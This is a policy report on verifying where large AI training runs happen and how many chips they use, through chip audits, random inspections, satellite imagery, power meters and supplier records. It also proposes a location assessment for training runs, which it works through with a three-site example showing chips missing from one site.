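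Even if inspectors also search for undeclared data centers, small omissions can add up. A developer might hide 4,000 chips' worth of work among declared jobs at known sites and another 4,000 chips in an undeclared building. Each amount would fall below a 5,000-chip limit for that search, but the developer would be using 8,000 chips in total. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each search at half the amount that would matter.

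## What can inspectors, records and satellite images establish?

To check a developer's account of its data center, verifiers can also ask to go inside and count the chips, or use satellite images of the building. Governments have used inspections and satellites for decades to check compliance with arms-control agreements, so these methods need little new technology. They can show that a site exists, roughly how big it is and whether the declared chips are there, but they provide much less evidence about which model the chips trained.

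### Counting the chips

Suppose a company declares 20,000 AI chips at a data center in Texas. An audit along the lines that Scher and Thiergart propose could work like this:

1. The operator gives the inspectors a list of every chip, with its serial number and its position in the racks. It has to do this before it knows which chips they will check.
2. The inspectors choose serial numbers at random, go to those racks and look for the chips. Since anyone can swap a label, they should also have each chip sign a new random number with its private key, if it has one.
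3. They put seals on the servers that show whether anyone has opened them, and point cameras at the racks.
4. They return later, check a new random sample, and compare the list with records of deliveries, repairs and scrapped chips.

Scher and Thiergart think the inspectors would probably install their own cameras instead of relying on the operator's. They also suggest joint monitoring of the gates where equipment enters and leaves. The START nuclear treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for this.

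A small sample can reveal a lot. If 5 percent of the 20,000 chips are missing, each random pick has a 95 percent chance of landing on a chip that is there. The chance that 60 picks in a row do so is 0.95^60, or just under 5 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one gap. Smaller gaps take more work:

| Chips missing out of 20,000 | Chance that a check of 60 finds a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
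|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (10%) | 99.8% | 29 |
| 1,000 (5%) | 95% | 59 |
| 200 (1%) | 45% | About 300 |
| 20 (0.1%) | 6% | About 2,800 |

The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of chips that are missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips were missing, or only 1 percent, inspectors would need about 300 checks.

An evader might therefore take a few chips from each of many sites. To assemble 5,000 chips, it could take 250 from each of 20 sites like the one in Texas. A check of 60 chips at one site would find a gap only about half the time, but if inspectors ran the same check at all 20 sites, the chance of finding no gaps would be less than one in a million.

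An honest operator can have chips missing too. If 200 chips are away for repair, a sample of 60 from the operator's list will include at least one of them 45 percent of the time. Inspectors need to see the repair records, and preferably the chips in the repair shop, before they accuse anyone. Sampling from the list also can't reveal chips the operator left off it. To find those, inspectors have to walk along the racks and count the chips.

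### Random and periodic visits

Rehman concedes that the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act don't have to come at regular intervals, but the word doesn't require random visits either. If the inspectors came every January, the operator in Texas could lend out 1,000 chips for the other eleven months. The chips would fill about 125 servers, which a few trucks could bring back before the next inspection.

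Random visits make it much riskier for the operator to lend chips to a secret training run. Suppose the loan lasts 90 days, about as long as GPT-4 took to train. If inspectors have a 1 in 30 chance of arriving on any given day, the chance that they never come during the run is (29/30)^90, or about 5 percent. If they come only four times a year on average, that chance is 37 percent. Inspectors who come during the run must also include a missing chip in their sample to detect the loan.

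A random visit loses most of its value if the operator hears about it two weeks ahead. Nuclear inspectors therefore make both scheduled and short-notice visits. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have signed with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the agency can generally request access on 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if its inspectors are already at the site.

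Another solution is to station inspectors on site permanently. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. Cameras are a cheaper way to cover the time between visits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites as a precedent the IAEA's increasing use of round-the-clock surveillance to supplement its inspections.

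A legal right to surprise inspections is no use if nobody uses it. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in any member country, and the host can't refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever demanded one.

### Estimating a site's size from space

Inspectors can only visit sites they know about. Satellite images can help find others, and they don't require the owner's consent. Epoch AI uses them for its public database of AI data centers, which it says covers 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of power capacity for computing equipment.

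Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful for estimating size, because nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates how much heat they can remove:

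computing power capacity = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lights and power supplies. Dividing the result by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by the server and network, gives the number of chips.

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study a site in Inner Mongolia that no American inspector can enter. They ruled out one zone because its buildings had too little cooling for powerful AI chips. Four buildings elsewhere on the campus had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. One image appeared to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, colored "ghosts" left by the fans showed that they were turning. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were running.

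Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* adjusts the capacity for reports that about 76 percent of the area's racks are occupied, which leaves 170 megawatts for the three buildings. It infers the type of chip from estimates of what Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened. It then estimates that the buildings hold the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That range is narrow enough to show that Horinger is far smaller than Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but too wide to detect whether 5,000 chips are missing.

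Epoch AI expects its estimates of power capacity to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. Larger errors can happen when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated a capacity of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside, although each can hold tens of thousands of chips.

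Satellite images are particularly good at exposing false claims about construction. In April 2025, the developer of a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, shows that parts of the foundations were still missing that month. The steel was only nearing completion around August. A single image would be enough to refute a claim that a model had been trained in a building like this one that spring.

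Thermal images could show when a finished building starts operating. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5-meter-resolution thermal image that shows warm cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. SatVu, which sells such images, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that they can prove a data center has gone into operation. But the machines in the Texas image were mining bitcoin, and an AI data center would also give off heat, so heat alone may not show which of the two a building is used for.

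### What satellites miss

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gave a figure of 44 percent in September. The missing capacity isn't necessarily secret, because Epoch AI looks mainly for large sites that opened in 2024 or later and its coverage outside the United States is still growing.

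Small sites are a more lasting problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic and think searching for buildings might work for sites with more than 50,000 chips. By either estimate, somebody could hide 5,000 chips in an ordinary industrial building.

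Analysts also need to know where to look. FAS considers satellite images poorly suited to finding unknown data centers, but better for following a known site over time. Epoch AI has had some success finding sites when it already knew the county. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, it found a large clearing there and saw that the buildings resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, according to FAS. A government can easily afford that, but a local campaign group may not be able to.

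### Permits, power and sales records

In the United States, data centers normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators. The application often gives the number and capacity of the generators, and sometimes the owner, address and blueprints. Epoch AI estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling at a Google site in Omaha based on its fans, almost exactly the figure in a permit. However, backup generators can't always carry the whole load, and many countries don't publish such permits.

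Images can also show when a company ignores its permits, without anyone having to enter the building. In 2024 the authorities in Memphis offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center. Photographs taken from a plane in April 2025 showed 35, which FAS calls a clear violation. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and 12 were visible in October.

Electricity records can show that a site is drawing a lot of power, but according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. No published study measures how often a test based on power use would misidentify other computing as AI training. Small training runs hardly stand out. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

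Sales records can help find chips in buildings that nobody has photographed. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips belong to identified companies. Another 1.1 million belong to Chinese owners, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Even a small fraction of those 3.4 million would be enough for a substantial secret project.

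New chips are easier to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced AI processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory they need. Inspectors could use these companies' records to work out how many chips to look for. Customs records could show which border a shipment crossed. However, a declaration may be false, as Singapore suspected with servers bound for Malaysia, and the buyer may move the chips again after they arrive.

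A reliable figure usually requires several sources. For the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's total power capacity, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. Some came from company reports and others from Epoch AI's own models of cooling and chips, so a mistake in one source was unlikely to affect them all.

### From a site to a training run

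Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site now has the equivalent of just over a million H100s. That is easily enough for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's and several other jobs at the same time, so images of the roof can't show which job produced a particular model.

It can even be unclear who uses a data center. Oracle owns the Abilene site, but OpenAI uses it. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, because rental deals are often secret. To connect a site with a model, an investigator needs the rental contract, the job logs or one of the technical methods for checking what chips have computed.

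Outside evidence can still limit what a developer can claim. If a developer declares three sites, a regulator can check that each one existed, had enough power and appeared to be running at the time. A developer making a false declaration would then have to match it to the construction dates, permits and chip sales, which is much harder than writing the wrong country on a form.

### How soon an international regime could start

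Most plans for verifying an AI treaty rely heavily on physical checks. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that seven included on-site inspectors and six included satellites. Scher and Thiergart estimate how soon the main measures could be ready:

| Measure | Estimated preparation time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chips, owners and locations | Under 1 year | Owners may leave chips out |
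| Counting and identifying chips on site | Under 1 year | Inspectors need access |
| Satellite images | Under 1 year | They are unlikely to tell AI data centers from others |
| Joint monitoring of gates | Under 2 years | It covers only declared sites |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case fitted to existing chips | 1–2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and install | Someone has to find the chips first |
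| Ping-based verification | 2–4 years | The chips' private keys must be secure |

These estimates are for technical preparation and assume that governments badly want an agreement. Scher and Thiergart compare the political will they assume to the American response to the September 11 attacks, but worldwide. Their figure for ping-based verification allows for a government that possesses the chips and can spend billions of dollars on cheating, which is why it may seem too cautious now that Nvidia's tool covers more than 100,000 chips.

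They recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for data centers. The world has tens of thousands of data centers, probably only a small fraction of which hold AI chips, and several sites can work together as one. Existing chips are harder to bring into such a system. Koopmanschap and Barten similarly conclude that if inspectors could track every new chip, they would have to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began, but that this search would become impossible if small groups of chips were enough to break the rules.

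Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification so that an evader would have to defeat several largely independent checks. One layer uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached to the chips, such as network taps and power sensors. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Those three need relatively little preparation, but the technical layers need more research, and until then a determined state could probably get around them. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because they are less robust than the six layers.

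Whistleblowers may be the best hope of finding a site that a developer has left off its list. An engineer who has worked on a training run in Malaysia knows about it even if the building looks like a warehouse. Scher suggests secure anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modeled on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Baker and colleagues caution that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

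Inspections need more staff as the number of sites grows. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as usable today but labor-intensive, and CSET expects ping-based checks to scale better. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting AI chips in fewer buildings to make monitoring simpler. The chips' owners could keep ownership and use them remotely. This would change little for a developer that already trains its models at a few enormous sites.

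### Who appoints and pays the inspector

It matters who appoints and pays an inspector, as NCC Group's work for TikTok showed. The existing arrangements differ widely:

| Arrangement | Who appoints the inspector | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| NCC Group's monitoring of TikTok | TikTok | TikTok |
| Audit under the EU's standard clauses | The exporter | The parties decide |
| Inspectors at US nuclear plants | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly the nuclear industry, through fees |
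| IAEA inspections | The IAEA, though a country can reject individual inspectors | Mainly member governments |

Having the industry pay for inspections is less of a problem if it can't choose the inspector. A nuclear plant's owner helps fund the commission that regulates the plant, but can't dismiss an inspector who finds a fault and hire a more lenient one. A fee on each declared chip could fund visits to AI data centers in the same way.

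Scher and Thiergart would use international inspectors. Scher would place full-time auditors from a "verification authority" inside companies such as OpenAI, and suggests that representatives of the member countries could staff it. Baker and colleagues leave more of the work to each country's intelligence agencies, which governments already pay for. Countries then don't have to agree on an inspector, but a third country may find it hard to check what another country's spies report.

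The definition in the Chip Security Act that allows periodic audits doesn't name an auditor. The Commerce Department would have to decide whether a chip owner could hire its own, as TikTok did.

### Trade secrets, security and sovereignty

Companies may fear that inspectors will learn their trade secrets. Counting chips requires no access to code or models, although the inventory would reveal to a competitor how much computing power a company has and what kind. Checking what the chips compute is far more intrusive. Scher and Thiergart warn that a government may come to consider its AI code as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons.

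Baker and colleagues would limit checks to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and analyze records with technology that keeps the underlying data confidential. Both sides would examine the monitoring devices before installing them. Several parties would have to approve any enforcement action, so that one government couldn't use the system to shut down a rival's data centers. These safeguards are sensible, but many of the devices don't exist yet.

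Inspections also create a security risk, because an inspector who can reach the servers could tamper with them or help somebody steal a model. The draft treaty on superintelligence would let more sensitive facilities rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less freely, under stricter security rules. These limits would protect the site but weaken the evidence, perhaps in the places where a government would prefer to hide a forbidden project. If the automated checks weren't good enough, the draft would require the operator to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

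Few governments like to let foreigners search buildings on their territory. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search. This would partly protect the host from searches made without specific grounds for suspicion, and other countries from a host that investigates itself too leniently. Scher and Thiergart accept that access is the main political difficulty, but argue that concentrating chips in fewer countries would at least reduce the number of governments that have to agree.

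Satellites avoid much of this dispute. Scher points out that nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START expressly allowed each side to use its own satellites and other intelligence systems, and forbade the other to interfere with them. A government could still refuse to let inspectors into a building that satellites had found. Baker and colleagues suggest treating such a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors can, and making the refusal itself a breach of the agreement.

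## What would a location assessment for a training run contain?

Inspections, power meters and timed replies are most useful when there is a written statement to compare them with. A TIA is such a statement, and its six steps apply fairly well to a training run. Nobody appears to have published a version for training runs, so the one below is original to this report. The most similar published plan is from Scher and Thiergart, who would first locate AI chips through owners' reports and inspections, or by monitoring the factories, and then monitor the chips themselves. An assessment would instead follow one run across all the chips it uses.

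### The six steps

Assume that a law makes developers prepare the assessment before any training run above a certain size. The steps could look like this:

| Step in a TIA | Duty for a training run | Who bears it | Evidence | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Map the transfer | List every site, its chips and dates, the planned number of operations, and where the people controlling the run work | Developer, with each site's operator | Rental contracts, chip serial numbers, network plans | Regulator, using chip sales records and building permits |
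| 2. Choose the legal tool | Name the rules that apply to each site, and any license or exemption | Developer and operator | Licenses, ownership records | The agency that issues the licenses |
| 3. Assess foreign law and practice | Find out whether anyone could block outside checks of the site | Developer, with the operator's help | Local law, access agreements, results of past inspections | Regulator |
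| 4. Choose safeguards | Propose location checks for each site | Developer | A plan for ping-based verification, meters, seals and logs | Independent technical experts |
| 5. Put them in place | Install and test the equipment before the run starts | Operator | Test results and first readings | Inspectors whom the developer didn't choose |
| 6. Review | Report changes during the run, and account for all the computation afterwards | Developer and operator, separately | Job logs, meter readings, hashes of saved states | Regulator, through samples and visits |

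The map has to be much more detailed than in a TIA. CNIL's form records the importer's country, but an inspector needs the address of a building. The assessment also has to identify the model. The EU's *Model Documentation Form*, which developers can use to comply with the AI Act, already has a field for evidence of a model's identity, such as a secure hash. It also covers the earlier models the developer built on, and the models and methods used to produce any synthetic training data. A developer that has filled in this form could reuse many of the entries and add where each part of the work happened.

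Each entry should state the source of its information, such as the developer's own measurements or a supplier. The regulator would then notice if three matching entries all came from the same email.

The assessment of foreign law changes the most. The insurer in Lyon had to ask whether the Indian authorities could read its files. A developer would ask whether the authorities, or the owner of the building, could refuse to admit inspectors or stop a meter from sending its readings abroad. If either could, and no other check made up for it, the developer would have to leave that site out of the run, just as an exporter must not send data it can't protect.

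Reviews would also have to be much more frequent. CNIL gives the example of a review every two years, but most training runs would finish long before the first one. A developer that added a site in the third month of a run would have to report it before using it, or the assessment would be wrong for the rest of the run.

### A run at three sites

Consider a developer that declares a run of 5 × 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips of the H100 class. It says that 50,000 are in Texas, 30,000 in Ohio and 20,000 in Norway. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If the chips average 40 percent of that peak, the run takes about 146 days:

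5 × 10^26 / (100,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40) ≈ 12.6 million seconds

The regulator assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. Both this figure and the 40 percent are assumptions for the example, and a real regulator would need values for each site. The whole run should draw about 140 megawatts. Meters that the developer doesn't control show the following:

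| Site | Declared chips | Declared operations | Expected power | Average meter reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 50,000 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 70 MW | 70 MW |
| Ohio | 30,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 42 MW | 42 MW |
| Norway | 20,000 | 1 × 10^26 | 28 MW | 16.8 MW |

The power in Norway is enough for only 12,000 chips. The other 8,000 should have performed 4 × 10^25 operations, or 8 percent of the run's total.

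Although 8,000 chips are a small part of this run, at the same efficiency they would pass the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 37 days. They also provide around ten times the computing power at which the new BIS rule applies.

The discrepancy could easily go undetected on the EU's form, because developers need to give the number of days of chip use to only one significant figure. The total would be 14.6 million chip-days for the declared 100,000 chips and 13.5 million for 92,000 chips, and a developer could round both to 10 million.

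The form's entry for energy is more precise, at two significant figures. The developer would declare about 490,000 megawatt-hours, while the three meters would add up to about 450,000. But a developer that doesn't know its energy use may estimate it from the computing resources it used. An estimate based on 100,000 declared chips will match that number even if 8,000 of the chips were never there. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page from the German regulator for energy and telecommunications, says that detailed requirements for documenting AI's energy use don't exist yet because the standards aren't ready. Two developers could therefore include different equipment in their figures, which is another reason for the regulator to rely on meter readings.

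### Explaining the gap

The regulator has to explain both the missing 11.2 megawatts and the missing work. Most of the possible explanations are innocent:

| Possible explanation | Next check | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the power bypasses the meter | Compare the wiring plan, fuel deliveries and cooling equipment with the reading | Generators or a second cable supplying 11.2 MW |
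| The site uses less power per chip | Measure a few servers during training | About 840 watts per chip, including everything |
| Chips joined late or broke down | Compare hourly meter readings with the job log | For example, 28 MW for 88 days and almost nothing for the other 58 |
| 8,000 chips never arrived | Count the chips and check the delivery records | Empty racks and a delayed order |
| The run was smaller than declared | Recalculate the total from the size of the model and its training data | About 4.6 × 10^26 operations |
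| Texas and Ohio did more of the work | Replay sampled steps there and time them | About 44 percent of peak speed instead of 40 |
| An undeclared site did the missing work | Check seals, gate records and traffic on outside cables, and interview staff | Chips that left Norway, or regular exchanges of data with an unlisted building |

All 20,000 chips may have worked as declared if some of the power bypasses the meter. They may also have done so if the site uses unusually little power, but that is hard to believe. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so a total of 840 watts per chip would leave only 140 for its share of everything else. Norway's cold air might reduce the power needed for cooling, but not by enough to explain a 40 percent gap.

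Counting chips is a quick way to narrow down the other explanations. If 8,000 of the 20,000 are missing, an inspector who looks for six chips chosen at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. But this works only while the chips are away. If the operator returns them after the run, the inspector will need the seals and gate records to find out that they left.

Absent chips would explain the low reading but not where the rest of the declared computation was done. It may never have been done, because the developer may have overestimated the size of the run. The regulator can make its own estimate. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and each token (a word or part of a word) of training data. A model with 2 trillion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach 5 × 10^26 operations.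 If the developer's records show only 38 trillion, the run was about 9 percent smaller than declared and no computation is missing. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the regulator would count only the parameters used.

It is harder to test whether the Texas and Ohio sites did the extra work. They would have had to run at 44 percent of peak speed instead of 40, which is plausible and might barely affect their power use. A developer with 8,000 chips in Malaysia could give the same explanation as an honest one. The regulator should therefore collect efficiency records from every site before it reveals its meter readings, so that a dishonest developer can't work out which figure would close the gap and declare it.

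A reading of 28 megawatts in Norway wouldn't have proved the declaration either, because the chips could have drawn that much while answering users' questions. The regulator would still need evidence of which chips the run used.

### When the developer owns the data center

Data law requires a transfer impact assessment (TIA) only for transfers between legally separate parties. If a rule on training runs copied this condition, a developer that rented chips from Oracle would have to prepare an assessment, but one that trained on its own chips might not. The requirement should therefore apply to a run regardless of who owns the chips.

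When a developer runs its own site, its assessment would still lack a second source, because the people who could contradict it work for the same company. The developer's Norwegian subsidiary might be legally separate, but it would hardly be an independent source. The insurer's host in Mumbai, by contrast, is a separate company with its own records and its own liability under the contract.

Suppliers would be more independent, because the electricity company, the chip seller and the firm that installed the cooling equipment all keep records for their own purposes. Baker and colleagues suggest using documents from data center suppliers to find hidden sites, and a regulator could use the same documents to check declared ones. The developer could list its main suppliers in the assessment and authorize them to answer the regulator's questions. Suppliers may not want to upset a large customer,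 but an electricity company would take a considerable risk by falsifying months of bills.

### When the developer is the one hiding the facts

A TIA can help an exporter find out where its data goes, but a developer with a secret site in Malaysia already knows about it. The developer would learn from the form only which documents it had to falsify.

TikTok's assessments were wrong about storage for almost three years, and the company says it didn't know. A developer that was deliberately hiding a site would be harder to catch, because it could make its contracts, logs and site list agree. The more a developer has to gain by lying, the less weight the regulator should give to its documents. A company that could lose its license over a Malaysian site has a much stronger motive to lie than one completing a voluntary register.

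Some developers will be closer to the insurer's position, though. A small developer may rent chips from a reseller that rents them from someone else, and never learn which building the chips are in. For that company, the questions in a TIA would be useful almost unchanged.

### Copies and clusters

A cluster of 100,000 chips needs a large power supply, which makes it much harder to overlook than a stray copy of personal data that can sit on a disk for years. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a developer could bury the transmission lines, but the construction would take a long time and be visible to satellites. The paper also considers sending inspectors to aluminum smelters, which already use huge amounts of power, to check that none has been turned into a secret data center.

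How visible the largest runs are will depend partly on the rule. Scher and Thiergart expect these runs to take place in a few large data centers if nothing restricts them, but if an agreement prohibits a run, they expect evaders to spread it widely and hide it. If developers only had to declare their sites, they would have little reason to hide runs or spread them out. Baker and colleagues warn that widely distributed training would weaken inspections. If such training worked well on thousands of ordinary consumer devices, checks that focus on AI chips would also miss it.

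A location assessment can establish where a developer trained a model but not where the model is now, because the finished weights are files that somebody can send to another country within hours. A regulator that wants to keep a model inside the country needs different rules for the weights.

### The country's law or just the place

Exporters usually devote most of a TIA to a foreign country's law. A rule on training, however, may depend only on where the chips were. Under English copyright law, for example, it matters whether any copying took place in the United Kingdom. A developer subject to such a rule could skip most of the legal analysis and focus on identifying its sites, which takes up only a few lines in a TIA.

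Sometimes the country's behavior still matters. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the rule that added license requirements for Malaysia and four other countries that it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with measures including import restrictions and new license requirements. A regulator that relied on inspections in such a country would want to know how its officials behave in practice, which a TIA also examines.

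### Self-assessment on file

The simplest design leaves the assessment with the developer until a regulator asks for it. The developer knows more about the run than anyone else, and it would have to write down what it knows before any dispute. This design could start quickly, and a regulator with only a few technical staff could examine a sample of the assessments. It also protects trade secrets, since the developer doesn't have to send every chip count to a government database. The EU's form works similarly. Developers keep the information until it is requested by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Office has to give a legal basis for its request and ask only for what is strictly necessary.

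TikTok's five assessments show how long a mistake can last when nobody checks the underlying facts. A penalty for false statements would help, but a separate report from the cloud provider would help more. The United States came close to requiring such reports in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud providers report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would also have had to verify their foreign customers' identities.

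The provider would have had 15 days to file the report and certify that it was "true, correct, and complete". If it later learned of an error, it would have had another 15 days to correct it. Violations could have led to a fine of up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Willful violations could have carried up to 20 years in prison.

The report would have covered the customer's owners, its payments, the planned dates, the type of chip and the estimated number of operations. It would also have listed the IP addresses from which the customer controlled its account, but would have given BIS no evidence of where the training took place. The provider knows which data center it is using, so one extra line on the form would have supplied the location.

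The proposal didn't become binding. In spring 2026, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, wrote in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology) that cloud providers still had no obligation to verify or report on their customers. Shenzhen University had used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips through Amazon's cloud, and the public learned of it only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

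Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also wants the government to make cloud providers screen customers that develop AI and report suspicious behavior, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). Support from one of the largest providers makes such a duty harder to call unworkable, but Microsoft can afford compliance staff more easily than a small competitor can.

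Opponents of the 2024 proposal had some good arguments. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, concluded in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the rule would not prevent attacks that use rented servers. It also thought the rule might take resources away from work that did prevent them. Other commenters on BIS's plans said that skilled attackers would get around identity checks and that foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States.

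The objection about evasion is much weaker for frontier training. A hacker may need only a few servers for an afternoon and can sign up with a false name. A customer that wants 20,000 chips for five months has to negotiate with the provider, which will want to know who is paying. The risk that customers will go elsewhere is more serious, especially if other countries don't adopt the same rule.

Some critics also fear government surveillance of private computing. The visiting fellow replies that providers would share customers' identities but not their files, much as banks report suspicious transactions. Adding the building's address wouldn't change that. But when the developer owns the data center, there is no separate cloud provider to file a second report.

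### Certification by a third party

An outside certifier could inspect a data center and confirm its location, capacity and monitoring equipment. Every developer that rented the site could then use the same certificate instead of doing its own inspection. The certifier could see the wiring plans and chip inventory without publishing them, which might make the arrangement acceptable to companies that would never show those records to a competitor's government.

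Kelly (2026), in *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*, reports that NATO members and their defense partners can now host sensitive data in Amazon's cloud. This is encouraging evidence that outsiders can examine a large cloud provider to a standard that several governments accept. However, approval to handle protected data doesn't show that anyone could certify where a particular computation took place.

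France's SecNumCloud scheme is a closer precedent. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, certifies cloud services that meet its security standard. The standard requires providers to store and process customers' data within the EU, and it limits ownership by non-EU companies. A certificate for training sites could similarly cover where the chips are and who controls them.

Regulators can also examine the provider directly. PYMNTS's *UK Regulators Put Big Cloud Under Bank-Style Oversight* (2026) reports that British regulators now scrutinize the cloud companies that run much of the banks' technology, as well as the banks. Police Scotland asked Microsoft for information for months and didn't get it. An authority with legal power over the provider could ask once on behalf of every customer and would be harder to refuse.

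In the example, a certifier could have confirmed before the run that the Norwegian site held 20,000 chips and that no cable bypassed the meter. It could also have looked for hidden rooms with undeclared chips, a check that Baker and colleagues propose and that is probably easiest during construction. But certification before the run would not have detected the later removal of 8,000 chips by truck. Certification suits buildings, power lines and ownership, which change slowly. Chips and jobs can move in a day, so they need seals or frequent readings as well. The regulator should also assign the certifier, even if the developer pays, to avoid the conflict of interest in TikTok's arrangement with NCC Group.

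### A license tied to continuous verification

The strictest design would let a developer train only while the evidence kept arriving. This would require its chips to answer timed challenges, its meters to send readings, and inspectors to find the seals intact. If a chip stopped responding, the developer would have to explain why or stop the run, instead of leaving the regulator to work out the cause.

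With monthly meter readings, the regulator could discover the problem and act before the 8,000 missing chips reached the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, which would take them about 37 days. If the regulator examined the file only after the run, it would be more than 100 days too late. Continuous measurements would also partly make up for the lack of an importer when a developer owns its data centers.

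The November BIS rule already includes duties that continue after a sale. The 2024 proposal would have usefully extended this by treating certain statements to the Commerce Department as continuing in effect until the company corrected them. If a location license did the same, a developer's statement that there were 20,000 chips in Norway would become false on the day the truck carried chips away, even if it was true when filed.

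A false alarm could be expensive. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, stopping 100,000 chips for a day because of a cut cable or broken meter would waste $4.8 million. A sensible license would give the developer a few days to repair the fault or offer other evidence, such as by letting inspectors visit immediately. The regulator would need staff who could tell a fault from an evasion in that time. Developers could also reasonably fear that a government would use the license to delay a company it disliked, so they would need a quick way to appeal.

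How strict the design should be depends mainly on whether a court or regulator could repair the damage later. In a copyright dispute, a judge can examine the logs after the run and award compensation, so a self-assessment with a penalty for lying is probably enough. If a government is trying to stop a hostile state from training a dangerous model, finding the missing site a year later is little help, and a license is worth the much greater burden. Certified sites would help in both cases because the developer and regulator would have fewer facts to establish for each new run.
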